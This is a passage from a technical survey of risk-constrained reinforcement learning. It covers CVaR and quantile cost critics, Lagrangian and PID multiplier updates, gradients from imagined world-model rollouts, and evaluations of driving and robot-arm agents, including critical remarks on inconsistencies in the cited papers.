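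A designer can also use several risk levels at once. Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002), in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, combine CVaR limits at different levels to shape the distribution of an investor's losses. A designer could likewise limit a robot's mean cost to 25 over all episodes and to 100 over the worst 1 per cent.

### A critic that learns the spread

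An ordinary cost critic estimates only the mean. To apply the Gaussian formula, the agent also needs a variance for each state and action. Tang and colleagues derived a recursion for it. Write Q for the mean of the cost still to come, V for its variance, c for the cost of the current step, and s′ and a′ for the next state and action. If the current state and action determine c, the two recursions simplify to

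Q(s, a) = c + γ · E[Q(s′, a′)],

V(s, a) = γ² · ( E[V(s′, a′)] + Var[Q(s′, a′)] ).

The variance thus comes from the spread in cost that remains after the next step and from the differences in expected cost between the states that step may lead to. For example, if an action leads with equal probability to a state with no further cost or to one with a further cost of exactly 40, the mean without discounting is 20. Neither state has any variance in its future cost, but the difference between them gives a variance of 400 and a standard deviation of 20.

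The critic outputs a mean and a variance. Each recursion provides a training target, and the loss is the squared error in the mean plus the squared error in the standard deviation.

Tang and colleagues applied this critic to reward in simulated driving. They gave α to the policy network as an input and drew a new value for each training episode, so a user could choose how cautious the trained car would be at run time. At low α, the car waited for wider gaps in traffic and collided less.

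Yang applied the Gaussian critic to a separate cost signal in Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC). The agent builds on soft actor-critic, a model-free method that reuses stored experience and keeps some randomness in the policy to encourage exploration. WCSAC trains the policy to maximise

Q_reward(s, a) − ω · CVaR_α(cost still to come from s and a),

where ω is the Lagrange multiplier, which now responds to the estimated CVaR instead of the estimated mean.

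The experiment described at the start of this section included three versions of WCSAC. All the constrained agents had a budget of 15, and the constraint applied to the mean for the mean-constrained agent and to the CVaR at the stated level for WCSAC:

| Agent | Mean cost | Worst half | Worst tenth | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 21.7 | 42.8 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| Mean constraint | 14.3 | 28.6 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
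| WCSAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 8.4 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

Each version of WCSAC met its own constraint, but only the one with α = 0.1 kept the cost of the worst tenth of episodes under 15. Its paths stayed well away from the hazard, while those at α = 0.9 still took some risk to save time.

Setting α = 0.9 is nearly the same as constraining the mean, yet the agent trained this way had less than a third of the mean-constrained agent's mean cost and earned more reward. The difference in risk level is too small to explain these differences. Yang trained each agent only three times, so a single bad run may account for much of the mean-constrained agent's tail.

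### Dropping the Gaussian assumption

The Gaussian formula can be badly wrong, as it is for Robot B. The robot's costs have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of about 87, so the formula gives 200 at α = 0.05, but the worst 5 per cent of its episodes cost 400 each.

Yang tested this with a toy game about a spy who carries out up to 100 missions. Bolder missions yield more information (the reward) and leave more traces (the cost). In one version, the agency dismisses spies who have found too little after five missions, so episode costs fall into two clusters. With the Gaussian critic, the agent stayed within budget for α from 0.7 to 1, but below that range it exceeded the budget by more as α decreased. With a quantile critic, it stayed within budget at every level.

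The quantile critic is an implicit quantile network. It takes the state, the action and a fraction τ between 0 and 1, and estimates the cost that a fraction τ of outcomes stay below. The training target is the cost of the current step plus the discounted value of a randomly chosen quantile at the next state. For τ = 0.9, the loss weights an estimate that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, which pushes the estimate up until about nine outcomes in ten lie below it. To estimate CVaR, the agent averages the critic's outputs for random values of τ between 1 − α and 1. Neither the training nor the CVaR estimate assumes a particular shape for the cost distribution.

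In Safety Gym, with a cost budget of 25 and α = 0.5, the worst half of episodes for the Point robot in the level 1 Goal task had an average cost of 38.3 with the Gaussian critic and 22.6 with the quantile critic. For the Car robot in the level 1 Button task, the average costs were 63.0 and 20.1. These averages come from ten training runs per agent and 1,000 test episodes. The quantile version took about twice as long per update.

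The shape of the distribution cannot fully explain the difference, because at α = 1 CVaR is simply the mean and the Gaussian assumption plays no part. But the Gaussian agent's mean cost in the Goal task was still 40.4 at that setting, against 23.4 for the quantile agent. Yang found that the Gaussian agent's Lagrange multiplier soon settled at a low value, apparently because its critic wrongly estimated that the policy was within budget, and once that happens the agent stops becoming safer.

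### Setting the multiplier from real episodes

Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, address this weakness. Their agent is also model-free and constrains the tail with a quantile critic, but it updates the Lagrange multiplier λ from the costs of recent real episodes:

λ ← max(0, λ + step size × (CVaR_α of recent episode costs − d)).

λ still rises when real episodes go over budget, even if the critic underestimates the tail. The critic's errors still matter because the policy learns from it which actions are risky. "Langevin" in the name refers to random noise in the training of several reward critics, meant to keep them from all settling on the same poor estimate.

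Keswani and colleagues also prove a bound on the critic's error. If δ is the root-mean-square error over all quantiles, the error in CVaR is at most δ/√α, because CVaR uses only a fraction α of the quantiles and in the worst case all of the error lies there. With δ = 3, the CVaR estimate may be off by up to 3 at α = 1, 9.5 at α = 0.1 and 30 at α = 0.01, which is more than an entire budget of 25. Cautious settings therefore need a more accurate critic. Keswani and colleagues also bound the probability of exceeding the budget, but their formula contains 1 − α where, by their own definition of the risk level, it should contain α. For a tail that falls off exponentially and α = 0.1, the printed formula gives 33 per cent and the corrected one 3.7 per cent.

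They tested the agent on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost budget of 25 and five training runs per task. Its mean cost was under budget in all ten tasks. In seven, it was the lowest of the six methods, including a tie with the quantile version of WCSAC. In the Ant speed-limit task, the agent had a mean cost of 3.6 and the highest return. In the Point and Car Goal tasks, WCSAC had lower costs, but the new agent earned more reward.

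The comparison reports mean costs, not the CVaR that the agent constrains, so it gives little information about the tail of the cost distribution. In one task the mean was 19.2 with a reported uncertainty of 20.2, so some episodes may have gone far over budget. In a driving simulator with random traffic, no method met the limit of 0.1 unsafe events per episode, though the agent came closest.

An agent can also train under this kind of constraint in a latent world model. In *Enhanced Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2024), a driving agent trains in latent imagination with a distributional critic, under a safety constraint set by a chosen risk level. SAMBA also constrains CVaR and uses a learned model, but without latent imagination. The next section covers how an agent obtains policy gradients for the tail from imagined trajectories.

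### Whole episodes and single states

Static CVaR, the CVaR of an episode's total cost, differs from CVaR applied afresh at each step. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) illustrates the difference with a chain of equally likely branches. Suppose an episode branches twice and costs 0 or 20 if the first branch goes left, and 10 or 60 if it goes right. At α = 0.5, the static CVaR is the average of the two worst of these four equally likely outcomes, (20 + 60)/2 = 40.

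The nested version works backwards. The worst half of the outcomes is 20 on the left and 60 on the right, and the worse of these is 60. This is the worst half of the worst half, or a quarter of all outcomes. After ten such branches, the nested version would cover one path in 1,024. A nested constraint with a moderate α can therefore be extremely cautious, and its α is no longer the fraction of episodes it protects against.

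WCSAC's critic estimates the distribution of all future cost, so its constraint isn't nested and doesn't compound caution at every step. The constraint isn't static either, because the agent compares this future cost with the full budget at every stored state, regardless of the cost already incurred. A robot that has already taken 24 unsafe steps gets the same budget as one that has taken none. Yang argues that this is a good approximation when discounting is strong or episodes are very long. The tests measured whole-episode cost, so they give evidence about the quantity that matters, but not a guarantee. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 proof that the usual risk-sensitive methods built on learned distributions optimise neither static nor nested risk.

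Static CVaR is harder to train because it has no ordinary Bellman equation, the recursion that lets a critic compute the value of a state from the values of the next states. The recursion works for mean cost because the average of the next states' average costs, weighted by their probabilities, is the overall average. But suppose a step leads with equal probability to an empty corridor or a crowded room, and only the room is dangerous. The worst tenth of all episodes is then the worst *fifth* of those that enter the room, so the overall CVaR at α = 0.1 can't be computed from the CVaR of each place at α = 0.1. The best action also depends on the past, because a robot that has already incurred a high cost in the episode is in the tail, while one that has incurred none may not be.

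The repair is to add the cost already spent to the state, a method that Muni and colleagues trace to Bäuerle and Ott in 2011. It uses the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev. For a fixed threshold η, minimising CVaR means minimising E[max(C − η, 0)], the expected overshoot above η. This is an ordinary expectation. Let z be the part of η that remains. It starts at η, and after a step with cost c it becomes

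z′ = (z − c)/γ.

Dividing by γ accounts for the discounting of later costs. The pair (s, z) contains everything from the past that the agent needs, so an ordinary Bellman equation holds for it. An outer search then finds the best η. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) shows that a different method, which gives each next state its own risk level, can fail to find the best policy.

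In the 2011 version, the agent gets no feedback until the episode ends and the overshoot is known. Muni and colleagues spread this feedback over the episode. In terms of cost, they penalize each step by the overshoot it adds, max(c − z, 0) − max(−z, 0), where c is the step's cost and z is the remaining allowance. With 2 units left, a step that costs 5 has a penalty of 3, and once the allowance has run out, every further unit counts in full. They prove that, with this change, repeated updates converge to the right answer from any bounded starting estimate.

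In one experiment, a robot crosses a grid where it loses 1 point per move and 10 for entering a crater, and its moves sometimes go astray. The robot maximises the CVaR of return, with no separate cost budget, and a single run yields policies for every risk level α. As α decreased, the robot switched from a short route past the craters to a longer, safer one at a value between about 0.6 and 0.5.

That method uses tables rather than neural networks. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) calls the running total "stock" and combines it with a neural network. The resulting agent played the Atari game Pong and could aim for a score chosen in advance. A latent world-model agent could carry z alongside its latent state in the same way, because updating z requires only the predicted costs. After deployment, it would need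 either a real cost signal or a cost head accurate enough to keep z correct over a whole episode.

### Optimized certainty equivalents

CVaR belongs to a wider family of risk measures, the optimized certainty equivalents. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, define them for a loss Z as

ρ(Z) = min over t of { t + E[g(Z − t)] }.

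Here t can be thought of as a loss that the designer accepts in advance, and g as the penalty for deviating from it. If g(u) = u, the result is the mean. If g(u) = max(u, 0)/α, the result is CVaR, by Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula. With an exponential g, the penalty grows ever more steeply as the loss increases. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) studies another broad family, spectral risk measures, which average all the quantiles but give more weight to the worse ones.

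For a fixed t, the problem becomes ordinary constrained reinforcement learning with altered rewards. Lee and colleagues can therefore use a standard algorithm such as PPO and adjust t and the Lagrange multipliers outside it. They prove that this solves the original problem exactly if, for every t in some range around the best t, at least one policy meets the constraints with some margin.

Their constraint applies to the values at single time steps, not to episode totals. This suits a graded quantity such as speed, where it is useful to limit the worst tenth of moments, but it is much less informative when the cost is either 0 or 1. If a fraction p of all steps is unsafe, the CVaR of the cost per step is p/α, up to a maximum of 1, so limiting it is the same as setting a stricter limit on the mean. Robots A and B both have 2 per cent unsafe steps, so their CVaR per step is the same.

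In four navigation tasks with the Point robot, the method brought the cost over the last ten episodes to zero, while unconstrained PPO had costs between 38 and 207. Return fell from 24.3 to 2.6 in Button, from 60.2 to 39.2 in Circle and from 21.9 to 13.6 in Goal, but rose from 0.9 to 2.4 in Push. Training took 5 to 10 million steps. The experiment shows that the method can enforce a strict constraint. It doesn't show an advantage over a strict limit on mean cost, because it didn't include an agent with that limit under the same conditions.

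### Choosing α and paying for it

The people accountable for the harm should choose α and the budget before training, because an engineer who adjusts α to improve the return has an incentive to move it towards 1. The right value depends on how harms add up. If each scuff on a wall costs the same to repair, the total bill depends on the mean, and α = 1 is reasonable. If one long collision is much worse than many brief touches, a small α is better. Touching a wall and hitting a person need separate costs and budgets, because a small α does not make up for a cost signal that treats them as equal.

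Lowering α usually reduces reward. In Yang's Goal task, the return was 28.9 without a constraint, 15.5 with the quantile critic at α = 1 and 9.2 at α = 0.5. In the Button task, it fell from 21.4 to 1.4 and then to 0.6, so most of the loss came from having a constraint at all. Zhang and Sjölund controlled the water level in two simulated tanks, with a target close to the danger level. At α = 0.1, their controller kept the water further from the danger level, and therefore also further from the target. However, Keswani and colleagues found that returns stayed competitive from α = 1 down to 0.2, while lowering α reduced the average cost.

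The need to check that the agent complies also sets a practical lower limit on α. In a test of 300 episodes, the estimate for α = 0.1 is based on 30 of them, and the estimate for α = 0.01 on three.

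## Updating the policy on imagined trajectories

A budget and a risk level determine which policies are acceptable, but a neural network learns by making small changes that raise a single number. The agent therefore has to combine the reward and the constraint in one objective and work out how each change to the policy would affect that objective.

### From a constraint to an objective

Take a budget on mean cost first. The Lagrangian of the problem is

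L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ · (C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0,

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. For each policy, let an opponent choose the λ that makes L as small as possible. If the policy is over budget, the opponent can make L arbitrarily low by raising λ. If the policy is within budget, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L = R(π). The policy that maximises L against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest return among those that meet the constraint.

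This form is hard to train on because the objective jumps at the budget. Capping λ doesn't help much. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) note in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the exact best response to a fixed policy is "bang-bang", with λ at its cap when the policy is over budget and at zero when it is under. Most agents therefore move λ in small steps.

The augmented Lagrangian gets such a step by charging the opponent for moving far from the current multiplier λₖ. Write g = C(π) − d for the excess over budget. The opponent now minimises

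−λg + (λ − λₖ)²/(2μ),

where μ is a penalty coefficient. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives the multiplier update

λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ + μg).

Substituting this back shows that the policy should maximise R(π) − Ψ, where

Ψ = λₖg + (μ/2)g² if λₖ + μg ≥ 0, and Ψ = −λₖ²/(2μ) otherwise.

LAMBDA trains its policy this way. (As and colleagues print 1/μ in place of 1/(2μ), but their update follows only from the latter.)

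Suppose the multiplier λₖ is 0.1, the penalty coefficient μ is 0.01, the predicted cost is 30 and the budget is 25. The excess g is 5, so the new multiplier is 0.1 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.15. The penalty term Ψ is 0.1 × 5 + 0.005 × 25 = 0.625. Its slope with respect to cost is λₖ + μg, which is also 0.15, so the policy update already uses the new multiplier, whereas with the plain Lagrangian it would still use 0.1. If the predicted cost were 10, λₖ + μg would be negative. The multiplier would drop to zero and Ψ would be constant at −0.5, so the policy update would optimize reward without any pressure to reduce cost.

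### Overshoot, oscillation and the PID correction

With the plain Lagrangian, the multiplier is a running total of past violations, and this makes it slow to respond. In a simple model, learning to earn reward pushes cost up at a constant rate a, and the multiplier pulls it down at a rate bλ:

dC/dt = a − bλ and dλ/dt = K(C − d).

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

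d²C/dt² = −bK(C − d),

which is the equation of a spring without friction. Cost swings above and below the budget indefinitely. The multiplier keeps rising for as long as cost is over budget, so it peaks just as cost gets back to d, and then drives cost further down than necessary. By the time the multiplier has fallen again, cost is on its way up.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, derive a general version in which the curvature of the objective can supply some friction. They saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most Safety Gym environments. Their correction comes from PID control, a standard engineering method that responds to the present error (proportional), its running total (integral) and its rate of change (derivative):

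I ← max(0, I + C − d),

λ ← max(0, K_P(C − d) + K_I · I + K_D · max(0, C − C_previous)).

The integral term alone is the usual multiplier. In the spring model, the proportional term adds friction, −bK_P · dC/dt, to the right-hand side. The derivative term responds to rising cost before the cost reaches the budget.

If the running total was 10 and cost has just risen from 27 to 30, then with K_I = 0.01, K_P = 0.02 and K_D = 0.05, the integral term is 0.15, as in the example above. The proportional term adds 0.10 and the derivative term adds 0.15, so λ = 0.40. If cost then falls to 25, the proportional and derivative terms become zero and λ returns to 0.15.

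In the level 1 Button task with the four-legged Doggo robot, the proportional term damped the oscillations at every budget from 50 to 200. A much larger K_I could also remove them, but the weight on cost then swung between its extremes and the agent earned less reward. Stooke and colleagues also divide the policy gradient by 1 + λ, so a large multiplier doesn't cause a large jump in the policy. Their agents are model-free and limit mean cost. SafeDreamer, a latent world-model agent, uses an augmented Lagrangian to train its policy and a PID multiplier in its planner.

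Later evidence for the PID rule is mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference from a plain multiplier after considerable tuning. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar criticism and adds that the rule has extra settings to tune and no theoretical guarantee. According to *SPPID* (2026), how to include the derivative term and still prove convergence is an open question. A newer controller in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also estimates outside disturbances and includes the PID rule as a special case. It showed less oscillation in tests, all of which were in simulation.

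### Two ways to get a gradient

The multiplier sets the weight on cost. The agent also needs the gradient of predicted cost with respect to the policy's parameters θ, which it can get in two ways.

One is to differentiate through the world model. The agent writes each random draw as a fixed piece of noise fed into a smooth function, so that the whole imagined trajectory becomes a smooth function of θ. For a single step, the chain rule gives

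dc/dθ = (dc/ds′) · (ds′/da) · (da/dθ),

where s′ is the next latent state and a the action. Suppose that steering one degree further left would move the robot's predicted position 2 cm away from a pillar, and that each centimetre lowers the predicted chance of a collision by 0.03. One more degree then lowers it by 0.06, and the agent learns which way to steer from a single rollout. The real cost signal could not provide this, because it jumps from 0 to 1 on contact and is flat everywhere else. The cost head's probability changes gradually. However, it is nearly flat where the head is confident, and a model can predict the right cost with the wrong slope.

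The other way is to score sampled actions. The probability of a rollout is a product of the policy's probabilities and the model's. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the model's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on θ. This leaves

∇E[C] = E[ C · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ].

The update makes actions in high-cost rollouts less likely and those in low-cost rollouts relatively more likely. It needs only the total cost of each rollout, so the world model can be a video generator or another model that is hard to differentiate. The update is noisy because a high total indicates that something in the rollout went wrong, but not which action caused it or what to do instead. Subtracting a baseline, such as the average cost of the batch, reduces the noise.

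### Letting the worst rollouts drive the cost gradient

A better multiplier rule doesn't protect against rare, very high costs if it responds only to the mean cost. On the Car Goal task in *Saute RL*, the PID agent had a lower mean cost than the plain Lagrangian agent (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th percentile (83 against 64). An agent with a CVaR constraint had a mean of 1.0 and a 99th percentile of 39, but earned slightly less reward.

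To constrain CVaR, the agent ranks its imagined rollouts by total cost and computes the cost gradient from the worst fraction α. With 100 rollouts and α = 0.05, it computes the cost gradient from the five worst rollouts and the reward gradient from all 100.

The reason lies in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which computes CVaR from a threshold η and the average overshoot above it. At the best threshold, a small change in η makes no difference, so the agent can hold it fixed while it differentiates with respect to θ. Rollouts that cost less than η contribute nothing. For N rollouts, of which k = αN are in the tail, the gradient is

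- (1/k) · Σ ∇Cᵢ over the tail, when differentiating through the model;
- (1/k) · Σ (Cᵢ − η) · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) over the tail, when scoring actions.

Suppose the five worst rollouts have costs of 12, 9, 8, 6 and 5, and the sixth worst has a cost of 4. The CVaR is 8. With η = 4, the scoring method gives the five rollouts weights of 1.6, 1.0, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2.

*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) studies the CVaR of return, without a separate cost, but it explains two weaknesses of the scoring version that also apply here. First, the scoring version discards most of the data. *BCPPO* (2026) cites a result that the noise can grow in proportion to 1/α, so going from α = 0.5 to 0.05 could increase the noise tenfold. Second, the gradient vanishes if the tail is flat, meaning that the worst rollouts all have the same total cost. If the six worst rollouts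 all leave the robot pressed against a pillar for 15 steps and have the same total, then Cᵢ − η is zero for each of them, and the agent gets no cost gradient however far it is over budget. Differentiating through the model avoids this cancellation.

A third problem is that an agent trained only on its worst returns never learns from its good trajectories, which Luo and Delage call blindness to success. This is less serious for a constrained agent, because it learns about reward from every rollout. Luo and Delage address the problem by adding a gradient for the individual quantiles in the tail, which an agent can learn from all the data. An earlier remedy samples risky situations more often but requires control over the environment's randomness. A world model should make that control easier, since the agent draws the model's random latents.

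Imagined rollouts also make large samples practical. At α = 0.01, an agent needs 500 rollouts to have five in the tail, and generating them in a world model takes computing time instead of 500 real episodes. However, more rollouts won't reveal a hazard that the model hasn't learned.

Short rollouts cause a further difficulty. If each one lasts 15 steps and ends with a critic's estimate of *mean* future cost, the ranking reflects only the luck of those 15 steps, and the critic averages away any later disaster. The agent needs a critic that learns the whole cost distribution, from which it can draw a random future cost for each rollout. The full update is then:

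```
Given: world model (held fixed), policy π with parameters θ,
       reward critic, cost critic that outputs quantiles,
       budget d, risk level α, multiplier λ, penalty coefficient μ

Repeat:
  1. Encode a recorded sequence to get a starting latent state.

  2. For i = 1 to N:
       roll the model forward H steps under π
       R_i = discounted predicted rewards
             + γ^H × reward critic's estimate at the last state
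       C_i = discounted predicted costs
             + γ^H × random quantile from the cost critic at the last state

  3. Sort the rollouts by C_i.
       k    = αN
       tail = the k rollouts with the highest cost
       η    = cost of the next rollout below the tail
       CVaR = average C_i over the tail

  4. w   = max(0, λ + μ × (CVaR − d))
     g_R = gradient of the average R_i over all N rollouts
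     g_C = gradient of the CVaR, from the tail only
     θ   ← θ + step size × (g_R − w × g_C) / (1 + w)

  5. Train both critics on targets from all N rollouts.

  6. λ ← w
```

Setting α = 1 gives the update for mean cost. In practice, the agent would average over many starting states. The budget must be in the same units as Cᵢ, so with γ = 0.997, a budget of 25 unsafe steps spread evenly over a 1,000-step episode becomes about 7.9 after discounting. Like WCSAC, this procedure limits the tail of future cost from each starting state, not the CVaR of a whole episode. Step 6 could also use the costs of recent real episodes, as Keswani and colleagues do, so that a model that underestimates cost cannot wrongly lower the multiplier.

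### A driving agent with a tail constraint

*Enhanced Safety in Autonomous Driving*, by Chu, Bai and colleagues, describes one of the few agents that combine latent imagination with a CVaR constraint. The agent learns a latent model of driving from images, using a diffusion model (a generator that turns noise into samples step by step) to propose latent states. It trains a policy and a Gaussian cost critic on imagined trajectories under WCSAC's constraint, which limits the CVaR of future cost at every step.

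Chu and colleagues leave several parts of their method unclear. They say they use an augmented Lagrangian but don't write out a quadratic penalty. The "worst-case actor" appears to be the ordinary policy trained under the CVaR constraint, since their pseudocode has no second policy. They list no cost head among the model's components. The pseudocode saves observations, actions and rewards from the real environment but not costs, although a later step reads costs from the same records.

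They also use α for two different things. It is the risk level, and it is the rate in a barrier function, a condition meant to keep a system away from the edge of its safe region. With h(s) ≤ 0 marking safe states, the condition is

h(sₜ₊₁) ≤ (1 − α) · h(sₜ).

At h = −10 and α = 0.1, the next value may be at most −9, so the car can use up only a tenth of its remaining margin in one step. A smaller α makes this constraint stricter. But Chu and colleagues then replace h with the CVaR, and because predicted costs are positive, a smaller α makes the constraint laxer. A CVaR of 20 must fall to 18 at α = 0.1 and to 10 at α = 0.5. The same α also serves as the risk level, where a smaller value is more cautious. Separate parameters would let a designer set the risk level and the required decrease independently.

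They tested the agent in the driving simulator CARLA and on a real indoor course with cones and boxes. The driving score combines route completion with penalties for infractions:

| Agent | Driving score, test scenarios | Driving score, other towns | Failure rate, real course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 91.2 | 95.3 | 3% |
| Without diffusion | 83.3 | 80.5 | 9% |
| Without safety mechanism | 80.4 | 78.9 | 11% |
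| Dreamer | 91.7 | 87.4 | 7% |
| LatentSW-PPO | 86.5 | 84.1 | 4% |
| Soft actor-critic | 78.2 | 76.8 | 14% |

LatentSW-PPO is an earlier driving agent with a latent model and a barrier constraint on each state. In the other towns, the full agent's collision rate was 0.2, compared with 0.5 for Dreamer and 1.2 for the version without the safety mechanism. When people walked across the real course at 1, 2 and 3 metres per second, the full agent failed in 1, 3 and 5 per cent of trials, compared with 5, 7 and 10 per cent for Dreamer.

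These results favour the full agent but call for caution. The agent's score in the test scenarios is 92.2 in the text, where it is called the highest, but 91.2 in the table, just below Dreamer's. According to the text, the agent also took slightly longer to train than the others, but the table lists 89 minutes for it and 155 to 170 for them. In the first set of results, the rows for time to collision and collision rate contain identical figures. The version without the safety mechanism did much worse than Dreamer, which has no such mechanism either, so it's hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the constraint. Chu and colleagues also don't report the budget, the value of α, the number of training runs or the cost in the worst episodes, so readers can't check from these results whether the agent met its CVaR constraint.

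Their "safety guarantee" is therefore a training objective, and they prove no bound on cost. Their diagram shows a safety check before each action, but in the pseudocode the agent takes the policy's action, adds exploration noise and executes it unchecked. The Gaussian critic can underestimate the tail, and so can the model that supplies its training data. Wang and colleagues make the general point in their survey that a CVaR term can't replace a check that a safe action exists, a calibrated estimate of physical risk or a constraint in the controller.

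### Overtaking with a budget on the mean

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking*, also train a driving policy in latent imagination. Despite the "risk-aware" in the title, they constrain mean cost. They update the policy by backpropagating through a Dreamer-type model, and they raise a Lagrange multiplier when the cost critic's average estimate is over budget.

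This policy is one of three "experts" that propose actions. The second reuses good plans from the previous time step, and the third follows standard hand-written rules for keeping distance and changing lanes. A learned router decides how many proposals to take from each. The agent then imagines the outcome of each proposal, discards proposals whose expected cost is over a budget and keeps the most rewarding of the rest. It keeps distinct manoeuvres separate, because averaging "brake and stay in lane" with "accelerate and change lanes" can produce a car that accelerates without steering enough. When the good plans vary widely, training pushes the router towards the rule-based expert.

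They tested the agent on a simulated four-lane highway, with 100 trials at each traffic density. The agent avoided collisions in 100 per cent of episodes in light traffic, 97.8 per cent at the training density and 91.6 per cent at 1.5 times that density. SafeDreamer's figures were 91.2, 85.0 and 78.5 per cent. Without the rule-based expert, the agent's figure at the training density fell to 85.4 per cent.

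The hand-written rules on their own avoided every collision at all three densities. The other cars in the simulation follow the same kind of rules, which may help. Liu and colleagues give no reward or cost for this baseline, so their results don't show what the learned agent gains in exchange for its collisions. They also report only average costs, which give no evidence about the tail of the cost distribution.

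### Training a robot policy in a video model

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies a constraint to a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Its world model is a 14-billion-parameter video generator, so the method scores sampled actions rather than differentiating through the world model.

For each instruction and starting image, the policy produces 16 imagined trajectories. One classifier judges from the predicted frames whether the task has succeeded, and a small safety head predicts the chance of touching an obstacle at each step. The cost of a trajectory is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities. The system standardises rewards and costs within the group of 16 and favours trajectories with a high value of

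standardised reward − λ · standardised cost.

The multiplier λ rises when the average cost of the 16 trajectories is over the budget of 0.2.

This constraint takes the tail over the steps within each trajectory, then applies the budget to the mean across trajectories. If three of the 16 trajectories had certain contact for 16 steps and the other 13 had none, the average would be 3/16, or 0.19, and the policy would be within budget, even though the CVaR across trajectories at α = 1/16 would be 1.

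The safety head learned from simulated data, with 750 collision and 750 collision-free trajectories for each group of four tasks. Policy training added no collisions, and the real-robot data contained only collision-free demonstrations. In simulation, with obstacles placed as in training, the policy completed the task without touching an obstacle in 53.3 per cent of trials, compared with 45.0 per cent for SafeVLA, a model-free constrained method and the best alternative. With obstacles in new places, the two were nearly equal, at 49.6 and 49.5 per cent. On real robot arms the gap was much wider, at 70 per cent against 36 per cent, but each of the five tasks had only ten trials.

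The multiplier's starting value mattered a great deal, even though adjusting the multiplier during training is meant to spare the designer from guessing a penalty weight. On one simulated task, safe success was 38 per cent with a starting multiplier of 0.1, 58 per cent with 0.2 and 26 per cent with 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 policy updates, and with the step size used, an average cost of 0.3 would raise the multiplier by 0.005 per update. The final policy's average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the budget, but the policy still touched an obstacle in 28 per cent of simulator test episodes on that task.

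## Allowing for errors in the learned model

A policy that stays within its cost budget on imagined trajectories can still exceed it in the real environment. This is partly due to ordinary prediction error and partly due to model exploitation, in which training steers the policy towards behaviour that looks good only because the model is wrong about it.

Choosing the policy with the lowest predicted cost tends to select one whose cost the model underestimates, even when the model is right on average. Suppose that 100 candidate policies all have a true cost of 30, the budget is 25, and the model's cost estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5. The lowest of the 100 estimates will be about 17.5, well under budget, but an agent that picks that policy will go over budget by 5. The same problem can arise in gradient training, which searches through far more than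 100 policies, although it doesn't choose from a list.

Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, give a bound on how far the real return can fall short of the predicted one. The same argument for cost gives

C(π) ≤ Ĉ(π) + Δ, where Δ is proportional to ε · Σₜ γᵗ(t + 1).

Ĉ is the predicted cost, and the sum runs over the steps of the rollout. ε is the largest mismatch between the model's transition probabilities and the real ones in the region where the agent uses the model. Without discounting, the sum is 120 for a rollout of 15 steps and 1,830 for one of 60. The agent can therefore limit Δ by keeping rollouts short, which makes it short-sighted, or by using the model only where this mismatch is small.

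A cautious risk level doesn't protect against errors in the learned model, because all the imagined rollouts come from that model. For example, the model may have a gap between two pillars where the real course has a wall. Random draws in the model change which way a moving obstacle turns, but the wall is missing from every rollout, so the robot always drives through the gap and the predicted CVaR is zero at any α.

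To represent that doubt, the agent needs several plausible models. If f stands for a model drawn from the plausible ones, the variance of cost splits into two parts:

Var(C) = E[ Var(C | f) ] + Var( E[C | f] ).

The first part is the randomness within each model, or aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the disagreement between models about the mean cost, which reflects epistemic uncertainty. A single model captures only the first part.

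### LAMBDA's five models

LAMBDA draws its plausible models from a probability distribution over the world model's weights. Each draw is a complete world model. To build the distribution, LAMBDA uses SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian), which fits a Gaussian to the values the weights take during training. LAMBDA updates the distribution every 200 training steps, counting recent values more heavily, and varies the learning rate in cycles so that the weights move through different regions. As and colleagues chose SWAG because it needs less memory and computation than training several large models separately.

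From each latent state in a batch of recorded data, the agent then

1. draws five sets of weights;
2. rolls each of the five models forward for 15 steps under the same policy;
3. computes the λ-returns for reward and for cost in each rollout;
4. keeps the largest reward estimate and the largest cost estimate, which may come from different models.

LAMBDA uses these two estimates to train the critics and update the policy with the augmented Lagrangian method. Suppose the five models predict costs of 10, 14, 9, 31 and 16, and the budget is 25. The average is 16, which is within the budget, but LAMBDA uses the highest prediction, 31, which is over it, and so makes the policy more careful.

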